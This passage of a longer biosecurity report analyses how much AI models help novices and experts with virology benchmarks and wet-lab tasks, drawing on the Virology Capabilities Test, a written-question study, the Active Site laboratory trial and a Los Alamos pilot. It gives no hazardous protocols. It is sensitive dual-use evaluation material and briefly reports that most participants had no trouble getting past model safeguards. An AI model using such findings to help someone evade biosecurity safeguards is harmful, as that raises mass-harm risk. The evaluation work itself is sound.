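SecureBio offers another explanation for the gap. The answer to each question is a consensus among a few virologists, and one virologist working alone is worse at identifying that consensus than SecureBio expected. Models have learned from papers, forums and patents written by a great many specialists. According to SecureBio, this lets a model draw on the "wisdom of the crowd", in which individual errors tend to cancel out.

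Pooling could have a large enough effect. Suppose three virologists each judge 74% of statements correctly, make their mistakes independently and decide by majority vote. The group would get about 83% of statements right and score about 40% on questions with five statements, nearly matching o3. A group of five such virologists would score about 54% and beat o3, even though no member knew more than before.

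Real experts share teachers, textbooks and blind spots, so they gain less from pooling their answers than experts with independent errors would. OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates answer open-ended questions adapted from LAB-Bench's protocol test. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, the median scientist scored 42% and the scientists' consensus scored 54%. That gain is substantial, but the test and its scoring differ from those of the Virology Capabilities Test.

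The obvious check is to have virologists take VCT as a group. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant in March 2025 for such a study. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 could already match a group of top-performing virologists. This weakens the objection that models win only because the virologists have to work alone. The result is less useful for testing the consensus explanation, because top performers would have scored above average even when working alone.

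The timing of the models' lead gives the explanation some support. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the median virologist before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The early lead therefore probably came more from knowledge learned from text than from extended reasoning. The timing doesn't explain the rise from 44% to 61% since then, which could come from better reasoning, better reading of images or wider knowledge.

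Models might instead be exploiting shortcuts, meaning clues in the wording that give answers away. For example, true statements might tend to be longer or more carefully qualified than false ones. SecureBio designed VCT-v2, which has 279 questions, to resist shortcuts better. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, so any shortcuts that the update removed probably account for little of its score.

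If the consensus explanation is right, a high score means a model can give a scientist something like the combined opinion of several specialists. That would be valuable to a laboratory with no such specialists nearby, though less so for problems that the specialists get wrong or that nobody has written about.

### When models disagree with the answer key

SecureBio found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. The experts may have been wrong, or the models may have learned the same mistake from the same sources, so the models' agreement with one another doesn't show which answer is correct.

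Experts do not always agree with each other either. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts assessed papers on whether microbes cause cancer. They usually agreed, but on 26 of 336 multiple-choice items (7.7%) no two of them gave the same answer. Some of these disagreements were about whether a study's sample was large enough, which is partly a matter of judgement. The review of VCT's questions should have removed many such items, but probably not all, since the bioengineering test from 22 research groups still had faulty questions after two rounds of checks.

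Under VCT's scoring, a few errors in the answer key can greatly distort scores. If the key were wrong about 5% of statements, someone who knew the truth about every statement would score only about 77% on questions with five statements. A model that scored 61% might then be much closer than it appears to the highest score that correct answers can earn. A model could also gain points by repeating the experts' mistakes.

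A laboratory can resolve some of these disputes by running the experiment both ways. This is slow and expensive, but it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Cai says that tests beyond the level of human experts will need new tools.

The expert baseline was most informative while models scored close to it, because it showed when they caught up. Now that models score far above it, it can't show whether a rise from 58% to 61% would matter in a laboratory. Comparisons with individual experts are also unreliable, because each expert answered only some of the questions. On another SecureBio test, GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

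A model can outscore every expert on VCT and still be unable to replace one. GPT-5.6 Sol had outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests when SecureBio's biologists worked with it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks but still needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited. VCT would not detect all of these limits because, as Cai points out, it tests only a single exchange, whereas in a laboratory the result of one attempt usually determines the next question.

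### From ordinary methods to dangerous ones

SecureBio says VCT "does not measure hazardousness per se". The test covers standard methods that scientists use every day for beneficial research, and a model gets no extra points for knowing anything dangerous.

SecureBio nevertheless argues that expert-level help is dual use, because a model that can troubleshoot ordinary methods can probably troubleshoot more worrying ones. It recommends overseeing such help more closely while keeping it available to legitimate researchers. It also says publicly available models should not give expert guidance on the methods most likely to enable mass harm.

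Later results support the claim that the skill carries over, at least on written questions. SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test contains similar questions about pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential for misuse. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on it and 52.0% on VCT. In Reflection AI's tests, Beam scored 61% on the pathogen questions and 52% on the text-only VCT-v2 questions. The pathogen questions may simply be easier, since human experts also did better on them, with a score of 31% above their median. The higher scores therefore don't show that models are better with dangerous pathogens than with other viruses.

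AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary published alongside VCT, treats the score as a reasonable proxy for useful ability in virology and argues that public access to such models raises biological risk by orders of magnitude. The reasoning is that a few hundred people have trained in top virology programmes, while hundreds of millions can use a chatbot. VCT supports the premise that models can answer hard virology questions. But the conclusion also depends on ordinary users being able to ask those questions and carry out the answers, which VCT doesn't test.

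### Could a novice ask the question?

VCT covers the problems that virologists think are most likely to stop a novice who has no experienced guidance. A common objection is that only someone who already knows a lot of virology could ask such detailed questions. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get a novice far enough to run into these problems.

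The reply is plausible for a persistent novice, but it leaves out the question writer's work. In VCT, an expert has already noticed the problem, chosen the relevant details and often supplied a clear image. In the bread example, a novice might say only that the loaf was flat and not mention the boiling milk, because they don't know that heat kills yeast. A good model's follow-up questions could bring up the milk, but VCT doesn't test for this, since it gives the model all the information at the start. Trials in which novices work with a model would test this better.

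The objection is much weaker for trained virologists, who can already describe their problems well. SecureBio asked some of the participants whether a model that matched their own VCT performance would make them more productive in the laboratory, and almost all expected large gains. All of those asked also said they did not currently use LLMs in their work, so in 2025 they were predicting the benefits of a tool they had not yet tried in the laboratory.

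## Do people do better work when they have the model?

In February 2026, two research teams published direct measurements of how much AI models help novices with biology. One team had people answer written questions, and the other had people work in a laboratory. Both compared people who had leading models from mid-2025 with people who had only the internet. The models helped a great deal with the written questions, but the gains in the laboratory were smaller and much less certain.

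### Novices answering written questions

Zhang and colleagues ran the written study for SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers. They recruited two groups of people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The first group was ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film or sociology, who spent two months answering written and multiple-choice questions. They alternated between working with and without models, so the researchers could compare the same people under both conditions. The second group was 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds who could program. Most of them did one long computer task, and the researchers randomly chose who could use models.

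The tasks came from eight sets, including VCT, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Participants had up to 90 minutes for a VCT question and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Participants with access to models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

Access to models raised novices' overall accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On VCT, novices averaged 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts averaged 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices averaged 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, while experts averaged 31.0%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. On the fourth, a test of general molecular biology methods, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices with models scored 25.3%.

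The comparison with experts slightly favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had up to 90. But the extra time can't be the main reason for the novices' lead, because novices without models had just as long and their scores hardly improved as they worked.

Models made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key research paper for this task, and they suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage. If they are right, models helped on other tasks partly by finding the right source. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

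Part of the large gain on VCT comes from the design of the test. Its web-search check meant that novices with only the internet were bound to do badly, and its all-or-nothing scoring makes the gain look larger. If every question had five statements and the judgements were independent, a score of 5.1% would mean getting about 55% of statements right, barely better than chance, and a score of 27.7% would mean getting about 77% right. The more than fivefold rise in the novices' score would then reflect only a 1.4-fold rise in their accuracy on each statement.

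That is still a real gain, since 77% is slightly above the 74% that corresponds to the experts' score. But only ten people answered the written questions. Some participants had also tested language models before, so they may have used them better than most novices would.

### Trusting and checking the model

On most of the tests, the best model working alone outscored novices who had access to models. On the molecular biology test, the model scored 49.2% and the novices scored 25.3%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the novices, who could not know in advance which model would do best. Even so, they must have missed or rejected many correct answers.

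Zhang and colleagues found that novices generally deferred to the models, and 80.5% of those with models asked for direct answers to key questions. But 83.1% also tried to check what the models told them, and 51.9% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Novices who deferred more tended to score higher.

Checking a model's answers can lower a novice's score if the novice can't tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and a novice rejects 40 of its answers roughly at random. About 20 of the rejected answers were right. If the novice's replacements are right 5% of the time, they add only 2 points, so the final score is 32 instead of 50. An expert who rejected mostly wrong answers would score above 50.

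The novices were also overconfident, with or without a model. When they said they were 100% confident, those with models scored about 45% on average, compared with about 35% for those without. Confidence was therefore a somewhat better guide to accuracy for people with models. In a laboratory, this overconfidence could lead someone to keep repeating a method that doesn't work.

Safeguards did not seem to hinder many people. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This figure comes from an analysis of what participants wrote, so it may miss some who had trouble but didn't mention it. About a quarter of those with models did mention a refusal.

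### Novices working in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the laboratory trial, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. All of them took a four-hour course on using LLMs before the researchers randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The LLMs ran without the filters that normally block risky biology answers. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks.

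The participants had five tasks: measuring very small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The researchers treated cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production as the core tasks, because together they model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used unrelated, low-risk materials for the different tasks, so nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous.

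Participants received goals but no protocols. They had to work out a method, learn to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which participants had used models.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference of one person is not evidence that models made people do worse.

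The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without. If models made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would appear by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

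The researchers also split the last four tasks into smaller steps, such as requesting the right materials. The paper reports that the group with models did better on 21 of 22 steps. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter account of the trial, reports 16 of 17. In both, the only exception is the last step of molecular cloning.

Leading on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps are not independent. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a few people who did well can put their group ahead on several steps in a row. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that compares how far each person got. It put the probability that AI models helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

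Some of this progress was only a faster start. In molecular cloning, people with models made their first request for materials sooner, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate as people without models. The models often gave them wrong information about what they needed, a problem examined in a later analysis of the chat transcripts.

The researchers pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that models would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Models could therefore have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The researchers put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

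### What the trial could detect

Before the trial, the researchers expected 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large (its statistical power). But so few people completed the tasks that the actual power was much lower.

If models had doubled the odds of success, about 12.4% of people with models would have finished, compared with 6.6% without, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting that difference. Even if models had tripled the odds, raising the success rate to about 17.5%, the chance would have been 73%. The lack of a significant difference in the main result is therefore weak evidence against a modest benefit.

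The trial gives much stronger evidence that novices rarely succeed at all three tasks under these conditions. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The respondents forecast success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. In a trial of this size, about 9 people without models and 21 with them would have succeeded, but the actual numbers were 5 and 4.

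Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, less than half the 27% forecast. The trial doesn't precisely measure how much models helped, but it does show that the forecasters expected too much from novices who had them. Both the forecasters and the researchers also overestimated people without models. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 58.5% of this group would complete molecular cloning, but only 18.4% did.

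The people who finished may also have been unusual. If success at molecular cloning and success at virus production were unrelated, about two people in each group would have managed both. Instead, at least five people in one group and four in the other did. A few able or persistent people probably accounted for much of the success in both groups, which makes the main result a poor guide to how much models help an average novice.

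The trial's other limits made the work easier than a real project in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and never asked anyone to join the tasks into one project. But participants could work only during the sessions, could not study at home, and had only eight weeks, while a determined person could take longer.

METR, which evaluates AI models and whose staff helped run the trial, reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. It also considers the trial valuable because it established how well novices do without models, which experts had disagreed about. This baseline would make a later trial's result, such as a 15-point gain, easier to interpret.

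### Two ratios that measure different things

Zhang and colleagues report that models made novices "4.16× more accurate". That figure is an odds ratio, whereas the laboratory trial's 1.42 is a risk ratio, so the two are not directly comparable. They do not show that models helped about three times as much on written tasks as in the laboratory.

A risk ratio divides one success rate by another. An odds ratio first turns each rate into odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If *p* is the success rate with the model and *q* is the rate without it,

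risk ratio = *p* / *q*

odds ratio = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [*q* / (1 − *q*)].

A success rate of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives about 0.219, which is a success rate of 18%. People with models were therefore about 3.6 times as accurate. This figure, the risk ratio, falls further below the odds ratio as the starting success rate rises. Starting from 50%, the same odds ratio would raise the success rate to about 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high.

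The trial's risk ratio of 1.42 does not correspond to a single odds ratio, because the conversion depends on how hard the task is. If the success rate started at 5%, a risk ratio of 1.42 would raise it to 7.1%, an odds ratio of 1.45. If it started at 50%, it would rise to 71%, an odds ratio of about 2.4.

The table puts the results of both studies on the same scales.

| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Difference in points | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
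|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions and computer tasks, overall | About 5% | Over 17% | About +12 | About 3.5 | 4.16 |
| Measuring small volumes | 77.6% | 81.8% | +4.2 | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | +6.3 | 1.54 | 1.7 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | +3.8 | 1.58 | 1.6 |
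| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 | 0.8 |

The gain on paper is about two and a half times the pooled gain at the bench when both are measured as risk ratios. In percentage points, however, it is slightly smaller than the gain in cell culture. For every 1,000 novices, models would lead to about 120 more correct answers on paper and about 136 more successes in cell culture. The ratio for cell culture is low mainly because more than half the novices succeeded without a model.

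A scientist deciding whether to use a model, or an official estimating how many more people could complete a task, mostly needs the difference in percentage points. A ratio on its own can make a rise from 1% to 4% look more important than a rise from 50% to 70%. The phrase "uplift at the bench" is too broad, because the results in the table range from a sizeable gain in cell culture to no sign of one in molecular cloning.

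### A smaller trial at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier pilot study at a US government laboratory. Ten employees with no wet-lab experience tried to get harmless bacteria to make a precursor of insulin, a task that takes about three days. Five of them, chosen at random, had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, while the other five had only the internet.

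On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed the task, compared with one of the five without. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still appear about 26% of the time, so the result is little help in estimating the size of any benefit. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which makes the comparison less clear because some of the help people needed came from experts instead of the model or the internet. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that OpenAI provided the models.

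The pilot is more informative about how models can fail novices in a laboratory. In early tests, the researchers used a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and sound, expecting beginners to find it easier to follow. It repeatedly told people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Participants also found it distracting and relied on the text instead. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to solve the problem, but participants said its long answers slowed them down.

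A written test would rarely reveal that a model had invented a button on a machine. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, points out that such a confident mistake can waste hours and may lead a beginner to improvise unsafely. An experienced scientist would see at once that the button wasn't there and probably know how to start the machine anyway.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy to measure uplift well, because people without the model could mostly complete it with some help. Active Site had the opposite problem, because almost nobody completed its three core tasks. A trial detects a benefit most easily when a moderate share of people succeed without the model. This is one reason Active Site's cell culture results are more informative than its main result.

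Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that small trials should concentrate on where and why people get stuck, because such trials can rarely produce statistically significant results. That makes sense for a study of ten people, but estimating how much models raise risk also requires numbers from larger trials.

### When trained staff do the laboratory work

Both trials asked beginners to decide what to do and then do it themselves. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes work that separated these two jobs. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 suggest changes to a common cloning procedure. Scientists carried out the suggestions and gave the results to the model, which used them to make new suggestions.

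By the end, the procedure produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of starting DNA. GPT-5 proposed 44 versions of one stage over five rounds, and the best gave a 2.6-fold improvement. It also proposed 13 versions of another stage in a single round, and the best of those alone gave a 36-fold improvement.

The scientists tested each version only once in the first screening. When they retested the eight best versions from the first stage, many of the gains shrank. This often happens when the highest results are picked from many single measurements, because some were high by luck. The 79-fold figure is more reliable because it comes from repeated experiments with the best versions.

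The work shows that a model can make useful suggestions when skilled people carry them out, but it doesn't measure uplift, because OpenAI did not have a group of scientists try to improve the same procedure without GPT-5. Specialists might have found most of the improvement themselves, or much less of it. The result also comes from a single procedure, which OpenAI chose partly because it was quick to test and easy to measure.

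Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes later work in which a model designed experiments for an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. Automation could eventually remove much of the need for manual laboratory skill. It had not done so in OpenAI's earlier project, where a robot reproduced most of the relative improvement but got only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did.

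*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two February studies, identifies an important case that neither tested, in which a novice could use a model to design an experiment and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice's lack of practical skill would matter much less. Outsourcing the work this way would let a small research group test ideas without its own laboratory, but it would also make the provider's checks on customers and orders more important.

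### What is known about skilled users

The trials of novices are weak evidence of how much a model would help a trained scientist at the bench. Trained scientists have less room to improve on routine work, but they can describe a problem accurately, notice bad advice and carry out good advice. They might gain less than novices on easy tasks and more on hard ones.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) still describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed. It says that how much AI helps may depend on what the user already knows, and suggests that experts might use it to fill gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. For example, a chemist who understands laboratory work but has never grown cells might gain more from a model than a beginner or a cell biologist would.

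Active Site checked whether previous biology experience changed how much models helped with cell culture and found no clear sign that it did. But all its participants were beginners or close to it, so we can infer almost nothing about professionals from this result.

As of late 2026, no published trial appears to have randomly assigned experienced scientists to do wet-lab work with or without a model, and no one appears to have repeated the Active Site trial with 2026 models. AI developers have run trials with experts, but mainly on written plans.

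METR urges researchers to start piloting trials with experts now. These trials are harder to run than trials with novices because experts are difficult to recruit and because success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. Even two virologists may have practised entirely different techniques, so a small trial could end up with most of the relevant experience in one group. Having each expert do some tasks with a model and others without, as Zhang and colleagues did with their ten novices, would reduce this problem.

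This gap in the evidence affects the use of benchmark scores to judge both usefulness to researchers and biological risk. Most people who would use a model for legitimate laboratory research are trained, as are some of those who could do the most harm with it.

### Why the gains on paper were larger

The simplest explanation is that models can't give people practical skill. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like, both of which are hard to explain in text.

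But practical skill can't be the whole explanation, because the results for individual tasks don't fit it well. Cell culture depends heavily on careful handling and on judging cells by eye, yet it showed the largest gain in percentage points. Molecular cloning involves more planning, such as choosing the right pieces of DNA, and it showed no gain. If practical skill were the main obstacle, the pattern should have been closer to the reverse. Participants chose which tasks to spend time on, so comparisons between tasks are less certain, but the models' frequent errors about materials offer a more direct explanation for the poor cloning result.

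Better benchmarks might have predicted this result. The researchers chose their models partly for their scores on LAB-Bench's cloning questions. On LABBench2, where models had no answer options to guess from, the best score for planning DNA work was lower than the best score in any other task family. Written test results may therefore be closer to laboratory results than they seem, if the written tests cover the same skill in a harder format.

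Poor prompting is another possible explanation. In the Active Site trial, 40% of people with models never uploaded an image, even though a photograph could have helped a model work out what had gone wrong. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at cell culture. That doesn't rule out poor prompting, because people who are struggling may ask for more help. The novices in the written study also did worse with the models than the models did alone, yet they still improved a great deal. Poor prompting would therefore explain the difference between the studies only if it was much worse in the laboratory.

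It may well have been worse, because experts wrote the questions in the written study and a novice could paste a whole question into a model, whereas a novice at the bench has to write the question. The trial's researchers suggest that beginners may not recognise incomplete advice or know what to ask next. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models helped less, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. This fits the idea that models were less useful for real problems than people expected, but it doesn't show whether poor questions or poor answers were the cause.

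The choice of questions and participants also contributed. Unlike VCT, the laboratory trial included ordinary techniques that people can learn from websites and videos. Most people who answered the written questions had no science background, while most of those in the laboratory were studying science or engineering. Both differences gave people without models a better chance of success in the laboratory, which left less room for models to produce a large ratio.

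Both studies used models from about the same time, so the models' age can't explain why the studies differ. It does limit what we can conclude from either study about current models. Newer models score higher on VCT and may give novices fewer wrong answers about materials, but nobody can calculate the effect at the bench from the rise in the score. The success rate of people with only the internet should change more slowly, so it will remain useful for comparison longer than the uplift estimate.

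METR says four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. It therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, using them to check how well benchmark scores predict real help, and relying on benchmarks for models released in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench but well above its estimate of $0.4 million for VCT. METR sees finding skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took a team of four more than a year.

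The proposal depends on developers being able to strengthen a model's safeguards if a later trial finds that the model helps too much. A company can do this while the model runs only on its own servers, but not reliably once people have downloaded it, so for downloadable models the evidence would need to come before release.

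## How do wrong protocols change the estimate of uplift?

Models gave no clear benefit in the Active Site trial's cloning task, and their advice was often to request the wrong materials. A benchmark can count such mistakes, but the damage they do also depends on the kind of mistake and whether the person following the advice notices it.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose a pupil asks a model for a plan to test whether a plant food makes cress grow taller. The table lists four ways the experiment could go wrong.

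| Error | Example | Would a written test detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The plan says to switch the lamp to "seedling mode", which the lamp doesn't have | Only if the answer key covers that fact |
| Wrong choice at a decisive step | The plan recommends a lawn feed that contains weedkiller, and the seedlings die | Usually |
| Omission | The plan has no tray without plant food, so there is nothing to compare the cress with | Only if the question writer thought of it |
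| Correct advice misapplied | The plan says one capful in ten litres, and the pupil puts a capful in a one-litre jug | No, because nobody carries out the plan |

Most protocol tests check for wrong choices, because those are easy to insert into a protocol. Written tests are worse at detecting invented facts about equipment, such as the red button in the Los Alamos pilot, because graders don't have the machine in front of them.

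Omissions are hard to detect both in tests and in practice. The pupil would discover the missing lamp setting within a minute and the weedkiller within a week or so. But the pupil can finish the experiment without an untreated tray and may never learn that the tall cress isn't evidence that the treatment worked.

An answer could also include every item on a marking list but put two steps in the wrong order. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, had a model write step-by-step instructions for common laboratory procedures. They found the instructions relevant, but say their marking lists still need to address the order of the steps and the clarity of the wording.

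Only a study with people can show how often a model's correct advice fails to help them, and the largest example comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the models identified the condition 95% of the time when given the scenarios directly, but less than 35% of the time when participants described them in conversation. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and medical advice is not laboratory work. Still, the models were capable of identifying the conditions in both cases, and ordinary users lost most of that benefit when they had to get the answer through conversation.

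### How small errors add up

Suppose a protocol has ten critical steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole protocol is right is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. The same model would score 95% on a test with one step per question.

The user may correct some of the errors. If the model gets a share *e* of the steps wrong, the user corrects a share *c* of those errors, and the protocol has *n* steps, then

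chance of a fully correct protocol = [1 − *e*(1 − *c*)]<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Share of errors the user corrects | Ten steps | Thirty steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 21% |
| Half | 78% | 47% |
| Nine in ten | 95% | 86% |

A novice may be close to the top row and an experienced specialist to the bottom one, so the same protocol is more useful to the specialist. Its advantage grows with the length of the work, from 35 points at ten steps to 65 points at thirty.

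The specialist doesn't always get more uplift than the novice, because uplift also depends on what each person could do without the model. On the ten-step protocol, a specialist who would have been right 90% of the time without it gains 5 percentage points, while a novice who would have been right 10% of the time gains 50. The specialist gains more when both would have struggled about equally without help. That could happen when scientists work just outside their field, where they don't know the method but can still recognise a suspicious instruction.

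Real errors are not independent, because a model that misunderstands the aim of an experiment may get several steps wrong at once. If a model always got either every step right or every step wrong, the ten-step protocol would be right 95% of the time even with no corrections, so 60% is a pessimistic figure for a model with this error rate.

The formula can overestimate how well users do, though, because it assumes that they never change a correct step. Suppose a novice corrects half of the model's errors but also introduces an error into one in twenty correct steps. Each step then has a 92.75% chance of being right, and the whole protocol has only a 47% chance. This novice would do better to follow the model blindly, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that deferring to the models was associated with higher scores.

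No trial described so far has directly measured how many errors novices and specialists notice in the same protocols. The available evidence suggests that general warnings are not enough. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, everyone in the Active Site trial took a course with exercises on dealing with invented answers, but participants still acted on wrong advice about materials. Participants who did better on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed at cell culture, but the researchers found no sign that they gained more from the models. That comparison was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference.

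### What went wrong in the cloning task

To complete the cloning task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17, choose a method of joining them, and then join them in the laboratory. The first two steps needed no practical skill. In the trial's records, people with models appeared to do both well, because 56 of the 60 who requested any materials requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

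In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a closer look at the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They found that many of the 56 people had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. The researchers recoded each person by what they used in their last attempt.

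| Stage reached | People with models |
|---|---|
| Joined the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right components | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The success rate at the hands-on step may therefore be 12 of 29 (41%), almost double the 12 of 56 (21%) based on the original records. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 used components or a method that could not have worked, regardless of their skill at the bench. The other 17 failed despite having a workable plan.

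The trial's original count was misleading because people got credit for a list that included the right answer. This made a planning failure look like a failure of practical skill. LABBench2 avoids the same problem in its protocol questions by requiring the model to name a single error.

As a rough calculation, if all 60 people had used a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. The success rate would then have been 32% in the group with models, compared with 18% in the internet-only group. That gap of about 14 points would match the one in cell culture, where models seemed to help most.

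This is probably too generous, because people who chose workable plans may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the hands-on success rate "could be as high as" 41%, and they note that nobody can know whether the people with unworkable plans would have made other mistakes in the laboratory.

The counts also don't show whether the model or the participant caused each wrong choice. The transcripts show that models often gave incorrect advice, but some participants may have misread good advice or left out information the model needed. All three problems reduce how much a model helps people, but only the first is clearly the model's error.

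### Why the internet-only group matters

All five counts in the table describe people who had access to models. They can show where those people failed, but not whether the models caused the failures, because people without models had to make the same choices. Establishing the cause would require the same counts for the internet-only group, based on what its members used in their last attempt.

Fourteen of the 76 people in the internet-only group succeeded at cloning. If 29 of the 76 had also reached the bench with a workable plan, their hands-on success rate would be 48%, not far from the other group's 41%. In that case, the models would have been no better than a search engine for planning the work, and correcting the models' errors could produce a real gain.

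If 45 people in the internet-only group had a workable plan, their hands-on success rate would be only 31%. In that case the models would have made planning worse but might have helped at the bench. Both scenarios fit the published success rates, but they suggest different effects from a better model.

The two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, but this can't settle the question because people's requests poorly predicted what they used.

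Another result from the trial may show where people with models fell behind. Participants had to make two DNA constructs. In the group with models, 22 people made at least one that was correct or nearly so, compared with 18 in the internet-only group. But only 12 of the 22 made both without an error, compared with 14 of the 18. Choosing the wrong components for the second construct would produce this pattern, but so could chance, because the numbers are small.

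Trials rarely produce this kind of evidence quickly. One difficulty for future trials, according to METR (2026), is finding the wrong advice in hundreds of pages of material. The recoding appeared about nine months after the main results, when several newer generations of models were already in use.

### How newer models do

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the mid-2025 models made in the trial, and that the older models handled low-quality prompts much worse. They conclude that a trial with newer models could find more uplift.

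The improvement on poor prompts may matter most for novices, since specialists can write precise questions for any model. However, these tests only evaluate a model's answers and don't involve trials with people.

Newer models are far from reliable at harder planning. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the BenchBench-Protocol test, uses 50 tasks from real laboratory notebooks. The model receives a scientist's request and a list of starting materials and must write a complete protocol. A program then simulates every step. The protocol passes only if it runs and ends with exactly one product, with the right DNA sequence. Any route to that product counts.

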